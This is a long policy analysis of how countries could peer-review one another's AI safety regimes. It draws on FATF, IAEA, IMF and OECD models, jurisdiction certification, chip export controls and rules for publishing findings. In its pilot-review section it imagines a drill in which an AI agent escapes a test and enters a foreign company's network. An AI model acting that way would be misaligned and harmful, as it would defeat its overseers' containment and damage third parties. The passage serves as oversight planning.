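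All this work compares ways of testing models. An institute could follow the guidance perfectly in a country whose government had no power to stop a dangerous model. Still, some of the members' habits would be useful in a review, such as stating in advance what they want to measure and recording every change of method. Canada's institute has also considered how evaluators can report their methods openly while withholding details that would help an attacker, a problem that reviewers of a national regime would face too.

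### What a review body would need

| Requirement | What the Network has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An agreement to cooperate on the science of testing | A promise by members to open their laws and regulators to review |
| Standard | Guidance on automated tests of models | Requirements that a state could meet or fail |
| Trained assessors | Model testers who have worked together | Lawyers and regulators, and training in how to review a regime |
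| Secretariat | Britain as coordinator | Permanent staff who answer to all members |
| Plenary | Regular meetings of members | Rules for adopting a report that the reviewed state dislikes |
| Follow-up | Further meetings and guidance | A duty to report on reforms, and someone to check them |

Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and described it as a gathering of separate bodies. The members have since chosen a coordinator but do not appear to have announced voting rules or a permanent secretariat. Adan and colleagues had proposed both. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies and other outsiders could observe. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the American and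 British ones, and one to three rotating places for the others.

That structure might suit research, but it would be risky for reviews. The United States and Britain would have a permanent role in organizing reports on themselves and their allies. In a FATF evaluation, by contrast, the assessed country has no say in who assesses it.

Money could provide the staff and training, but the mandate is harder to obtain because it has to come from ministers rather than institute directors. Britain's 2027 G20 presidency is one possible source. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so any text it adopted would probably be too general to review a country against.

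A smaller group could move faster. Half of the Network's members (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission) signed the September call for an international institution, according to the Hindustan Times list of signatories. They have therefore endorsed common standards and some form of verification, at least in principle.

### Who would be reviewed?

The nuclear regulator is the obvious host for a nuclear review, but few countries have an equivalent for AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an article by a former OECD official, argues that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. In AI, a country might send a diplomat, a research director or a digital minister, and the few existing AI ministries cannot investigate companies or punish them.

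The AI safety institutes in Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States cannot promise that a legislature will pass a law or that a regulator will hire inspectors. Singapore's grew out of a university research centre, and South Korea's belongs to a government-funded research institute. The British and American institutes are part of departments that promote industry. The EU's AI Office is the main exception in the Network because it both tests models and enforces rules on their developers. But the Commission would still have to propose any change to the AI Act, and the European Parliament and member governments would have to approve it.

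The United States would be especially difficult to review, because it is still deciding who should oversee developers. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that in October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reviewers would have to speak to the task force, the Commerce Department and California's emergency office, none of which could make commitments for the others.

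Reviewers would also need to examine the country's own institute, including whether its warnings reach someone who can act on them. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that Germany has not yet settled this for the institute it decided to create in June 2026. If institutes ran the reviews, their staff would be judging foreign colleagues whose cooperation they need for joint tests.

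Reviews would work best if a minister invited the reviewers, named every agency that must cooperate and agreed to respond to the findings. The institute could serve as the technical contact.

### What kind of body should do it?

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends FATF as a model for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's programme on advanced AI. FATF also began with the G7, and now includes China. It encouraged countries to set up financial intelligence units, which receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. Shankar thinks AI safety institutes could similarly help put the G7's principles into practice. He is less confident about copying FATF's ratings and lists. Governments could restrict a badly rated country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but the G7 countries would first have to agree far more closely on AI policy.

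Shankar's comparison suggests a supporting role for the institutes. Financial intelligence units supply some of the assessors for FATF evaluations but do not run them, and FATF judges how well the units do their own work. The units exchange information through a separate organization, the Egmont Group. On this model, the Network would remain a technical group, and a different body would examine national regimes, including the institutes.

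Belfield expected the Network to develop into something much stronger. In his plan, the institutes would begin by testing new models and sharing data, while governments used the AI summits to bring their rules closer together. An International AI Agency would then check whether companies and states kept to the agreed rules, at first by comparing published documents and later by auditing data centres. He argued that if the institutes agreed on the steps for a test, and their governments wrote those steps into domestic regulation, the steps would become an international standard.

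The Network has taken the first of these steps by agreeing on guidance for one kind of test, but there is little sign of the second. The guidance is voluntary and meant for evaluators, and the Network has shifted its stated purpose from safety toward measurement. Belfield's agency would also deal mainly with companies and their data centres. He contrasts it with an earlier proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, for an organization that would monitor and certify jurisdictions. That proposal is closer to peer review, though Belfield thinks the two differ only in degree.

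Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that a central institution is the right answer. He cites the response to the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the internet in 1988. Separate security incident teams formed in different countries and companies, and in 1990 they created an association to share information. No central authority took charge of every incident. He wants AI institutes to develop the same way, with comparable tests and accreditation to show that an institute can handle frontier models securely. In a July 2026 article on the UN dialogue in Geneva, the Atlantic Council also argued for a federated network. It called for continuous mapping of which countries can perform which tasks, with less emphasis on ranking them.

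A distributed network would be easier to build because much of it already exists, and it could survive the loss of a member. But it would not reveal whether a government ignores its own institute. Security teams can share a warning without asking whether a foreign ministry acted on the last one. Under Komaitis's accreditation, outsiders would examine an institute's skills and security, but not the laws around it.

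Accreditation could still create demand for wider reviews. *Safer together*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that members recognize one another's safety evaluations so that developers don't have to repeat the same test in every country. A regulator that relied on a foreign test would want to know how the institute that ran it works, whether its government can influence the results, and what happens when a model fails. Aviation authorities care about foreign regulators for a similar reason.

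The IPS Journal article comes closest to proposing peer review. It cites the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which the parties assess one another's laws and enforcement. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that the group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under evaluation cannot veto the findings. The convention also accepts "functional equivalence", which means countries may use different laws if the results are comparable. This would suit AI well, because one country might give inspection powers to a new regulator and another to its cybersecurity agency.

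The anti-bribery group has relied on one member to lead, a weakness that an AI group would probably share. *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026) says that for 25 years the system was built on the assumption that one of its 46 parties would set the pace, and that this assumption no longer holds. The description fits the United States, long the most active enforcer of laws against foreign bribery, where President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement in February 2025. An AI review scheme that depended on American leadership could lose it just as quickly.

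### Would reviews drive the United States away?

The strongest practical objection is that reviews would damage cooperation that already works. Technical staff can agree on how to run a test even when their governments disagree about regulation. If the same staff reported that a member's laws were inadequate, ministers might choose delegates for their loyalty and withhold data. The United States has particular reason to object. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and a report that the country has no federal safety regulator would do little to serve those interests.

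Access to American models can disappear quickly, as Britain has already found. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC reported that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

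This dispute shows that politics already affects technical cooperation even without reviews, so keeping reviews out of the Network would not fully protect the joint tests. But if Britain's institute led a critical review of the American regime, the administration could again ask developers to withhold their models from the institute, and Britain has no comparable models to withhold in return.

It would be safer to keep the reviews separate from the Network's existing work. Governments that want reviews could organize them under a separate agreement, borrow individual experts from the institutes, and leave the Network's meetings and joint tests as they are. The OECD could provide the secretariat, since it already supports the anti-bribery reviews and houses FATF's staff. The United States could stay in the Network without joining the review agreement. That would leave the most important regime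 unexamined at first, but if the other members pressed for a review inside the Network, they might lose their access to American models and still not get one.

### What a pilot could look like

As of December 2026, no government or institute appears to have proposed or begun a peer review of a national AI safety regime. The OECD publishes an index of countries' progress on its AI principles, but this is not a peer review. The pilot below is an illustration, and the countries named in it have not volunteered.

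Suppose South Korea and Singapore invited a review of how they handle reports of serious AI incidents. South Korea has a binding AI law and Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance, so reviewers could compare the two approaches. The subject is narrow, and governments can discuss it without exposing a model's weights. Incident reporting also has support. Around 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Singapore's foreign minister has called for quick reporting across borders.

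The two hosts and the reviewers would first agree on a short list of questions in place of a full standard:

- Which events must a developer report, and do they include events during testing or internal deployment?
- Who receives the report, and how soon?
- Can that office demand more information and check what the developer says?
- Who decides whether to warn other companies and foreign governments?
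- What has the government changed after earlier incidents?

One team of six would review both South Korea and Singapore. It would have a leader who has run a regulator, a lawyer, an official who handles incident reports in aviation or cybersecurity, two model testers from institutes in the Network, and a coordinator to organize the work and draft the reports. None would come from either country, so the hosts would not be judging each other.

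| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | Each host answers the questions, lists its own weaknesses and collects the files on past incidents |
| Month 4 | The team reads the material and chooses which files to follow and whom to interview |
| Months 5 and 6 | The team spends one working week in each country |
| Months 7 and 8 | The hosts correct errors of fact, and the team completes its reports |
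| Month 9 | The participating governments discuss the reports, and neither host can veto its own |
| Months 17 and 18 | Three reviewers, one of them new, return to each country for two days |

The team would spend Monday on the law and the next two days on files and interviews. It would ask when and how the host's officials learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and what they did that day. It would also talk to developers without officials in the room. On Thursday, as an exercise, a reviewer would hand the duty officer an invented report that an agent had escaped from a test and entered a foreign company's network. The team would time how long the news took to reach someone with the authority to act. On Friday it would present its findings to the minister.

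Such a review might find that the institute recognized the danger within an hour but no one knew which foreign office to call. A government could fix that in weeks. If the team found that developers had no duty to report incidents during testing, the host might need a new law, and after a year the team could check only whether the host had drafted one.

The reviewers' work would be modest. If each reviewer spent ten days preparing, five in each country and ten on the reports, the team would need 180 working days. Follow-up visits would add 12, for a total of 192, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year. The hosts would also have to prepare, and judging by IAEA reviews, that would probably be the larger burden.

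The participants should decide in advance what would count as success. A reasonable test is whether the team found a serious gap missing from the host's self-assessment, and whether the host had closed it, or at least introduced the necessary bill, by the follow-up. Finding nothing new in either country would be a reason to redesign the review before extending it.

South Korea and Singapore would be fairly easy hosts for a review, because the leading American and Chinese developers have their headquarters elsewhere. Britain would be harder but more useful, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the government would have to let foreign officials examine how the department that promotes AI responds when a test goes wrong.

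## What would make a state act on an AI review?

South Korea or Singapore could host the pilot review and then change nothing. A non-binding finding leads to reform only if ignoring it would harm the government in some way. In AI, that harm could take five forms, each with its own conditions.

| Source of pressure | What would have to be true in AI | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Ministers mind what other governments think, and the finding is clear enough to embarrass them | Evidence from other fields |
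| Domestic politics | Legislators, journalists or companies at home take up the finding | Evidence from other fields |
| Market reaction | Investors or customers expect a weak regime to cost them money | Disputed evidence from finance |
| Conditions on trade | Large markets act together and can trace the AI behind a product | Evidence from aviation and shipping, where tracing is easy |
| Access to chips or cloud computing | The few suppliers agree, buyers have no substitute, and licences depend on the safety regime | Working controls, but for other purposes |

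Britain's record on foreign bribery shows how the first two can work together. In October 2008 the OECD's anti-bribery group published a severe report on Britain's outdated laws, and warned that foreign companies might need to take more care when dealing with British ones. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The government's law reform adviser had also recommended a new law, so the review was not the only cause. For an AI review to have a similar effect, a parliament would first have to see weak regulation as an embarrassment, but some governments present light regulation as an achievement.

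Market reaction looks less promising. Officials fear FATF's lists because banks judge customers partly by country. But a company that buys a frontier model deals with one of a few developers and can examine that developer's safety record directly. It would learn little more from a poor rating of the developer's home country. Investors might prefer a weak regime if it let developers release products sooner.

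### The proposal to certify jurisdictions

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, built a whole scheme on trade and access to chips. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or AI projects. It would leave out AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence use. The scheme has five steps:

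1. The IAIO sets a minimum standard with national regulators. In one version, each state must license large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Its auditors check whether a state has put the standard into law and can enforce it. They would probably also assess results, as FATF does.
3. The IAIO certifies the state or refuses. A small state can ask the organization to monitor its firms for it, but the state itself must punish violations.
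4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. A carmaker that designed its brakes with an uncertified country's model could not sell the car in a certified one.
5. Certified states also refuse to export AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified jurisdictions. They could withhold models too.

Trager and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> operations as an example of the training threshold, which would be adjusted over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that pose systemic risk.

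An optional rule would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that went on trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Normally, a government has to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this rule, the punishment would go ahead unless governments cooperated to stop it.

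Tracing which AI models contributed to a product is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer inspecting a brake cannot tell which model helped to design it, whereas an aviation authority can easily identify the country an airline comes from. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and that supply chains can make AI products almost impossible for a regulator to understand. They pointed to timber certification, which follows wood from the forest to the shop, and to techniques for marking digital files, but neither method would show that an engineer had asked a foreign model for advice.

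The bans would also have to survive a challenge under world trade law, which lets governments restrict imports to protect life, health or essential security. Judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expected well-designed controls to pass if they reduced risk. A ban on a dangerous model would be easy to defend, but it would be much harder to defend banning a chair because a model from an uncertified country helped to design it, since the chair is as safe as any other.

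Trager and colleagues cited two trends as evidence that such regimes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, and compliance with FATF's Recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither trend has a comparison group. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, and ICAO did not begin audits until 1996. Their better evidence is a 2022 study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But countries usually join trade agreements because they expect to gain from the trade, so the finding may not apply to a safety agreement that uses trade as a penalty.

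### How much sovereignty certification costs

Unlike a peer review, certification produces a pass or a fail, and other countries have already written the consequences into their laws. The reviewed state may also have to stop trading with a third country that fails, a duty that no peer review imposes.

A state would still keep much of its control over AI regulation. National regulators would deal with the developers, so international staff would not need to enter a laboratory or see a model's weights. Trager and colleagues describe these regulators as a "firewall" against leaks. Each state could also choose which laws to use to meet the minimum standard. It would give up the final say on whether its regime is adequate, and some control over its trade policy. It could legally refuse the audit, but it would lose the same markets as a state that failed.

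### A small importer and a frontier host

The scheme would have very different effects on a small country that buys its advanced chips and most of its models abroad and on a country like the United States, which is home to frontier developers and controls many of the inputs that everyone else needs.

| If the state lacks a certificate | Small importer | Frontier host |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Loses supplies within a generation or two of hardware | Keeps designing chips, and its allies are unlikely to cut it off |
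| Models | Loses foreign services, but keeps any weights it has already downloaded | Has its own |
| Export markets | Loses any certified customer for goods made with AI | Loses customers only if they can manage without its models |
| Cost of complying | Low, because the IAIO can monitor its firms | High, because the rules restrict a leading industry |
| Danger avoided if it complies | Mostly misuse and hidden training runs | The most capable models |

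The importer would probably comply. Belfield, who proposed a similar rule for chips, argues that no one can stockpile them for long because each generation soon falls behind. He adds that the supply chain runs through only the United States and four of its allies (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). A country with no frontier developers would also give up little by regulating them. Its certificate would still have some value to other countries, since it would stop a developer from moving there to escape stricter rules.

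The country that hosts the frontier developers would feel far less pressure. In theory, Taiwan could refuse to make American-designed chips, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print them. Both depend on the United States for their defence, so neither is likely to do it over a failed AI audit. Import bans would make customers abroad give up some of the best models. They also couldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, although the developer could lose sales of its other products.

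The EU has the strongest means of pressing a state to act on a review, because it can keep AI systems that break its rules out of a large market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, compares the IAIO's trade conditions to this power. But the AI Act regulates companies and their products. An American developer can satisfy the European Commission while the American government changes nothing, and the developer then has less reason to demand reform at home.

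Trager and colleagues saw much of this problem and suggested reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states could also run their own assessments of other countries, as the United States does for its aviation ratings. A small group of states could begin the scheme without the rest. They expected developers under strict rules to lobby for the same rules abroad, and all developers to fear that one disaster would turn the public against the industry, as happened with nuclear power. They conceded that if a key state left, others might follow, and the stronger version of the scheme might collapse.

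These answers would help bring a frontier host into the organization, but not discipline it. A host with a reserved seat would help judge its own regime, and IMF staff were timid towards large members even under much weaker pressure. The host could also protect itself by threatening to leave, since the other members would know that refusing its certificate could destroy the scheme. Realistically, they could at most expect the host to comply while its own government favoured regulation.

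### How the United States has used its control of chips

The United States has already tried the fifth step for its own purposes. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 allied destinations and capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Companies could avoid the caps by meeting American conditions. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some system of country tiers and using chips to make deals with undecided states, but warned that too much control would shut American companies out of foreign markets.

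The Trump administration suspended the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it. It considered a new framework in March 2026 but withdrew it before publication, according to Fudan University. A replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Department can add other countries. They also need a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives companies from China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The department also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which is close to Trager and colleagues' fourth step.

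The new rule lists the five countries because the department sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. How well a country regulates AI plays no part, so Singapore still needs licences even though it helps lead the Network's joint tests and has proposed a UN convention on AI safety. American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A safety review could influence a state here only if Washington offered easier licences to countries with good results. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the department already has the authority to attach conditions to exports. Its proposal aims to prevent smuggling and misuse, so using such conditions to reward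 good regulators would go beyond it.

Small states do respond to this kind of pressure. Around the time of the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That information would also be useful to a safety regulator, though Malaysia was presumably trying to reassure Washington about smuggling.

The control has limits even for its present purpose. Restricted chips still reach barred buyers through third countries, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The law is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department can now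 regulate the practice without a new statute. The rule restricting remote access also removed controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the United States has moved away from one part of the fifth step. Finally, a country that spends three years reforming its regulator to earn access to chips needs to know that the offer will still stand, and American policy has changed direction several times in less than two years.

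Too much pressure could also send importers elsewhere. Tech Policy Press warned that allies and neutral countries might build alternatives if they came to see American controls as protectionist or unpredictable. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) examines an institution that China proposed in 2025, whose only membership requirement would be sovereignty. A government that expected to fail certification might prefer that organization, especially if membership brought chips and models. The review of treaty proposals mentions a gentler inducement, sharing AI technology with countries that join.

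### Milder routes

Governments could attach smaller consequences to a review without creating a new organization. Of these, mutual recognition of test results has the most support from other fields. Accreditation bodies, which vouch for laboratories and certifiers, belong to two international networks, the IAF and ILAC, whose members evaluate one another and accept results produced under one another's supervision. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks could support mutual recognition in AI but must first extend their work to it. The World Internet Conference already counts membership in them when it rates countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). If foreign regulators stopped accepting a country's tests, its developers would have to repeat them abroad and would have a reason to lobby for a better regime at home. This is still conjecture for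 AI, because few countries require such tests.

Procurement is easier to start, since a government can decide by itself to buy AI only from countries with a satisfactory review. US law has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment since 2019, which shows that governments will exclude foreign suppliers on security grounds. The ban did not make China change its laws, and it is a guess that purchasing rules would lead another state to reform its AI regulator.

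Pressure from insurance and liability is equally speculative. Insurers could charge developers more in countries with weak oversight, but they would need loss records that hardly exist yet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American proposal, would protect developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models if they joined a certified private regulator. Governments could make such protection depend on the country receiving a good review. Developers would then have a reason to want a good result, but not necessarily a strict reviewer.

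National parliaments and courts can act on a finding even in a country too powerful for trade pressure. Congress eventually did so with the Corporate Transparency Act. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on reports by the UN's climate panel when it ordered the government to cut emissions faster. The court could do so because it found that human rights law required the government to protect people. Judges in an AI case would need a similar duty to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries differ in whether an evaluation's results have any legal consequence.

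A government could promise, before the reviewers arrive, to answer every recommendation in parliament within a fixed time. British ministers already aim to answer reports from parliamentary committees within two months. They can reject a recommendation, but they have to say why in public, and the opposition can ask about it again the next year.

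## Should the findings be published?

An AI scheme should probably publish its ratings and recommendations, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret or intelligence source. A government's promise to answer every recommendation in parliament means little if members of parliament cannot read the recommendations. FATF publishes all its evaluations, while the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which nuclear plant operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, keeps its plant reviews confidential.

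### The rules of six bodies

| Review | Who decides on publication | What the public does not see | When the rest appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF evaluation | FATF; the country has no veto | Documents the country handed over in confidence | Ordinarily within six weeks of adoption |
| IAEA regulatory review | The host government | The whole report, if the government asks the IAEA to restrict it | After 90 days at the latest |
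| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Each government for its own report; all parties for the summary of the meeting | Anything secret under national law, and the debates | Around the time of the review meeting |
| IMF Article IV report | The member, whose consent the IMF presumes | Highly market-sensitive material, details of unannounced policies, some results of debt forecasts | Within 14 days of the Board's discussion, if all goes well |
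| ICAO safety audit | ICAO, under rules agreed with its members | Detailed findings, which governments can read on a restricted site | Scores go online once ICAO has settled the results |
| WANO plant review | WANO and the plant's operator | Everything | As a rule, never |

FATF gives the assessed country the least control. The country can comment on the press release, but FATF's secretariat decides the final text. Six weeks is an optimistic target, since FATF tells the public to expect about two months, and Singapore's report took at least nine weeks. Publication is also less complete after the evaluation. For a country in regular follow-up, such as Singapore, FATF publishes its analysis of new laws but not the country's account of its progress on the roadmap. Readers will therefore learn whether Singapore changed a law, but not whether its police now pursue more complex cases, unless the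 government tells them.

ICAO publishes countries' safety audit scores online but keeps confidential its audit reports on how well they protect airports and aircraft from attack. A security report could help a terrorist, for example by describing an unguarded airport gate, while a low safety score for pilot licensing embarrasses the government. ICAO once kept most safety results from the public too. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that it would name any state that had not consented to publication by March 2008.

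### What publication adds

The main argument for publication is that it lets people outside government apply pressure. Parliaments, journalists and companies cannot act on findings they have not seen, and other governments have little reason to press for reform in private if doing so would use up a favour. FATF's lists suggest that such pressure can work.

Publication also exposes lenient reviewers. Anyone can now read the 2007 report on Japan's nuclear regulator and see how few lines the team wrote about the regulator's independence. A reviewer who expects specialists to read the report has a reason to give evidence for a favourable verdict. But this check is weak if the specialists share the reviewers' assumptions. The IMF published its flattering reports on Iceland and the United States before the financial crisis, and few readers objected.

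Countries that took no part in the review can also learn from a published report. A government drafting its first AI law could see which reporting duties worked elsewhere and copy them without waiting for its own review.

Public trust may be the reason an industry accepts reviewers. The legal writer Monica Washington argued in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997) that the loss of public confidence after Chernobyl made nuclear operators rethink their resistance to outside regulation. Some hoped that international involvement would make national regulators more credible. A secret review could improve a regulator but could not reassure the public, who would never hear the result.

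### Does publication make reviewers less candid?

Keeping the findings confidential may make people more willing to cooperate with a review. A regulator's staff may admit a fault to a foreign colleague but not to a newspaper, and a minister may refuse to invite a team at all if the opposition will read its report. A US federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own review body, had given some of its reports to the national regulator on condition that they stayed private, and a campaign group sued to obtain them. The court ruled for the regulator, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government released it. The British and American AI institutes also depend on developers' cooperation, so they have the same reason for caution.

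The IMF has the best evidence on what happens when publication becomes normal. According to its *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), the IMF published about 96% of its country papers between 2014 and 2022, up from 92% between 2009 and 2012. Over the same periods, the share of published papers with deletions fell from about 21% to 12%. The fall probably reflects calmer financial markets, but the IMF also thinks governments may have become more comfortable with public discussion of their banks.

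In surveys for the review, most of the IMF's Executive Directors, national officials, civil society groups and mission chiefs (the economists who lead country visits) agreed that the rules protect candour. About 40% of the directors still thought the rules gave too much weight to the independence of staff. Most mission chiefs feared that broader rights to change a report would lead governments to negotiate over its wording and make it less candid. That risk comes from editing reports before publication and is separate from the risk of publishing them.

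To limit such editing, the IMF does not show a government the draft report before it goes to the Board. Afterwards the government can ask for factual corrections, or for deletions on narrow grounds that exclude political embarrassment. The IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) counts about 2,000 requests for corrections to documents from 2023. The IMF rejected 17% of them, but fewer than ten because they would have changed the staff's assessment. Most of the other rejected requests were attempts to improve the presentation or add to an argument.

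These figures cannot show whether staff softened a finding before anyone asked them to, as some did before 2008. Surveys are also weak evidence, because few officials will say that their own reports lack candour. A better test would compare the language of reports on the same country before and after it began publishing them, though economic conditions would have changed too. The IMF's record does show that a review body can publish nearly everything without driving its members away. But its members have a treaty duty to take part, whereas states could decline a voluntary AI review.

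Governments that refuse publication are often not protecting secrets. Between 2014 and 2022, IMF members kept 65 of more than 1,600 country papers private, and 11 countries accounted for 41 of them. In about 78% of those cases, the IMF had received no request for changes or had approved every request, so political sensitivity may have played a part. Governments also publish more readily when something they want depends on it. Every stand-alone report on an IMF loan that the Board considered from 2021 to 2023 became public, because the IMF's head will generally not recommend a loan unless the borrower agrees to publish. In 2023, 96% of reports on ordinary consultations became public.

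Publishing regulatory reviews has not been a great obstacle for the United States. The NRC put the IAEA's 2010 and 2014 reports on its website. In her paper on a third mission, Gavrilas listed greater public confidence among the benefits. The risk she described to the NRC's reputation came from taking staff away from reactor licensing to prepare for the visit.

### What is secret in an AI review?

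Reviewers of an AI regime would see sensitive information. This could include unrepaired security weaknesses at the regulator or a developer, results of dangerous-capability tests that show how to make a model assist with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, developers' trade secrets, and warnings from an intelligence agency about theft or sabotage. But reviewers are assessing how officials handle this information, so they can usually report a failure without disclosing the information itself.

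| Subject | Public report | Annex for participating governments | Stays with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Every missing power | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff | Numbers, qualifications and vacancies | Nothing | Names of staff in sensitive posts |
| Security weaknesses | Whether the regulator looks for them and checks repairs | The type of weakness and how serious it is | Where it is and how to exploit it |
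| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether the regulator received the results in time and understood them | The kind of capability and the level the model reached | Instructions and methods that would let others reproduce it |
| Commercial secrets | Whether the regulator can demand them and protect them | How it used them in a decision | Weights, code and training methods |
| Intelligence warnings | Whether a warning reached the right office, and how long it took | The general subject | The source and how the agency obtained it |

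Gaps in a regulator's legal powers belong in the public report because anyone can find them by reading the statute. Staff numbers are a slightly harder case, because a developer might take more risks if it learned that the regulator had only two people able to examine a model. But a company that deals with those two people every month already knows how few there are, so secrecy would mainly keep the information from parliament.

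Leaving out a company's name often won't protect the company. A reader who learns that "a leading developer" in London delayed an incident report will think of Google DeepMind. In such cases the reviewers should publish what the regulator did and move the details of the company's conduct to the annex.

### A design with three levels

No AI review body has adopted rules of this kind. The design below borrows from the IMF and ICAO, and the time limits are suggestions.

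1. Before the visit, the host accepts a closed list of four reasons for withholding a passage: an unrepaired security weakness, a dangerous method, a commercial secret or an intelligence source. Embarrassment, diplomatic difficulty and a coming election do not count.
2. The reviewers write at least one public sentence for every finding, even if most of the evidence goes into the annex. The host has four weeks to object to a sentence and must name the reason. If the reviewers disagree, three officials from other participating countries decide.
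3. The public report contains the ratings, all the recommendations and the host's reply. It also states how many findings have material in the annex, and for which of the four reasons.
4. After the participating governments discuss the report, the host has 14 days to object to publication, or 28 if it asks for more time. If it says nothing, the secretariat publishes. If it objects, the secretariat publishes a short notice with the dates and subject of the review and the fact that the host refused.
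5. A year later, the reviewers check the annex again. They publish what the host has repaired and state how many weaknesses remain.

Suppose the team finds that outsiders can reach a developer's model weights through a faulty test server, and that the regulator knew about the fault but never checked the repair. The published finding could read: "The regulator does not verify that developers have corrected serious security faults." The recommendation to start verifying would also be public. Other governments would learn from the annex that the fault put model weights at risk. Only the host, the developer and the reviewers who examined the case would know which server it was.

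The fourth step follows a change that the IMF's staff proposed in 2024 and its Board broadly supported. Under the proposal, a member that asks for more time and then stays silent is presumed to have consented after 28 days. If it refuses, the IMF announces the refusal. Previously, a government could postpone its decision indefinitely. Türkiye's report appeared 212 days after the Board considered it in January 2023. Members can still opt out of presumed consent. According to the IMF, 27 had done so by March 2026, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The IMF would not publish their reports without explicit permission, but would announce that they had made no decision.

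FATF's rule, which allows no veto, would create more pressure. But a new scheme needs volunteers, and the first countries to host a review would be taking a political risk that others had avoided. It seems reasonable to begin by letting them refuse publication, as long as the refusal is announced publicly. The participants could remove the veto once a few countries had published without much harm.

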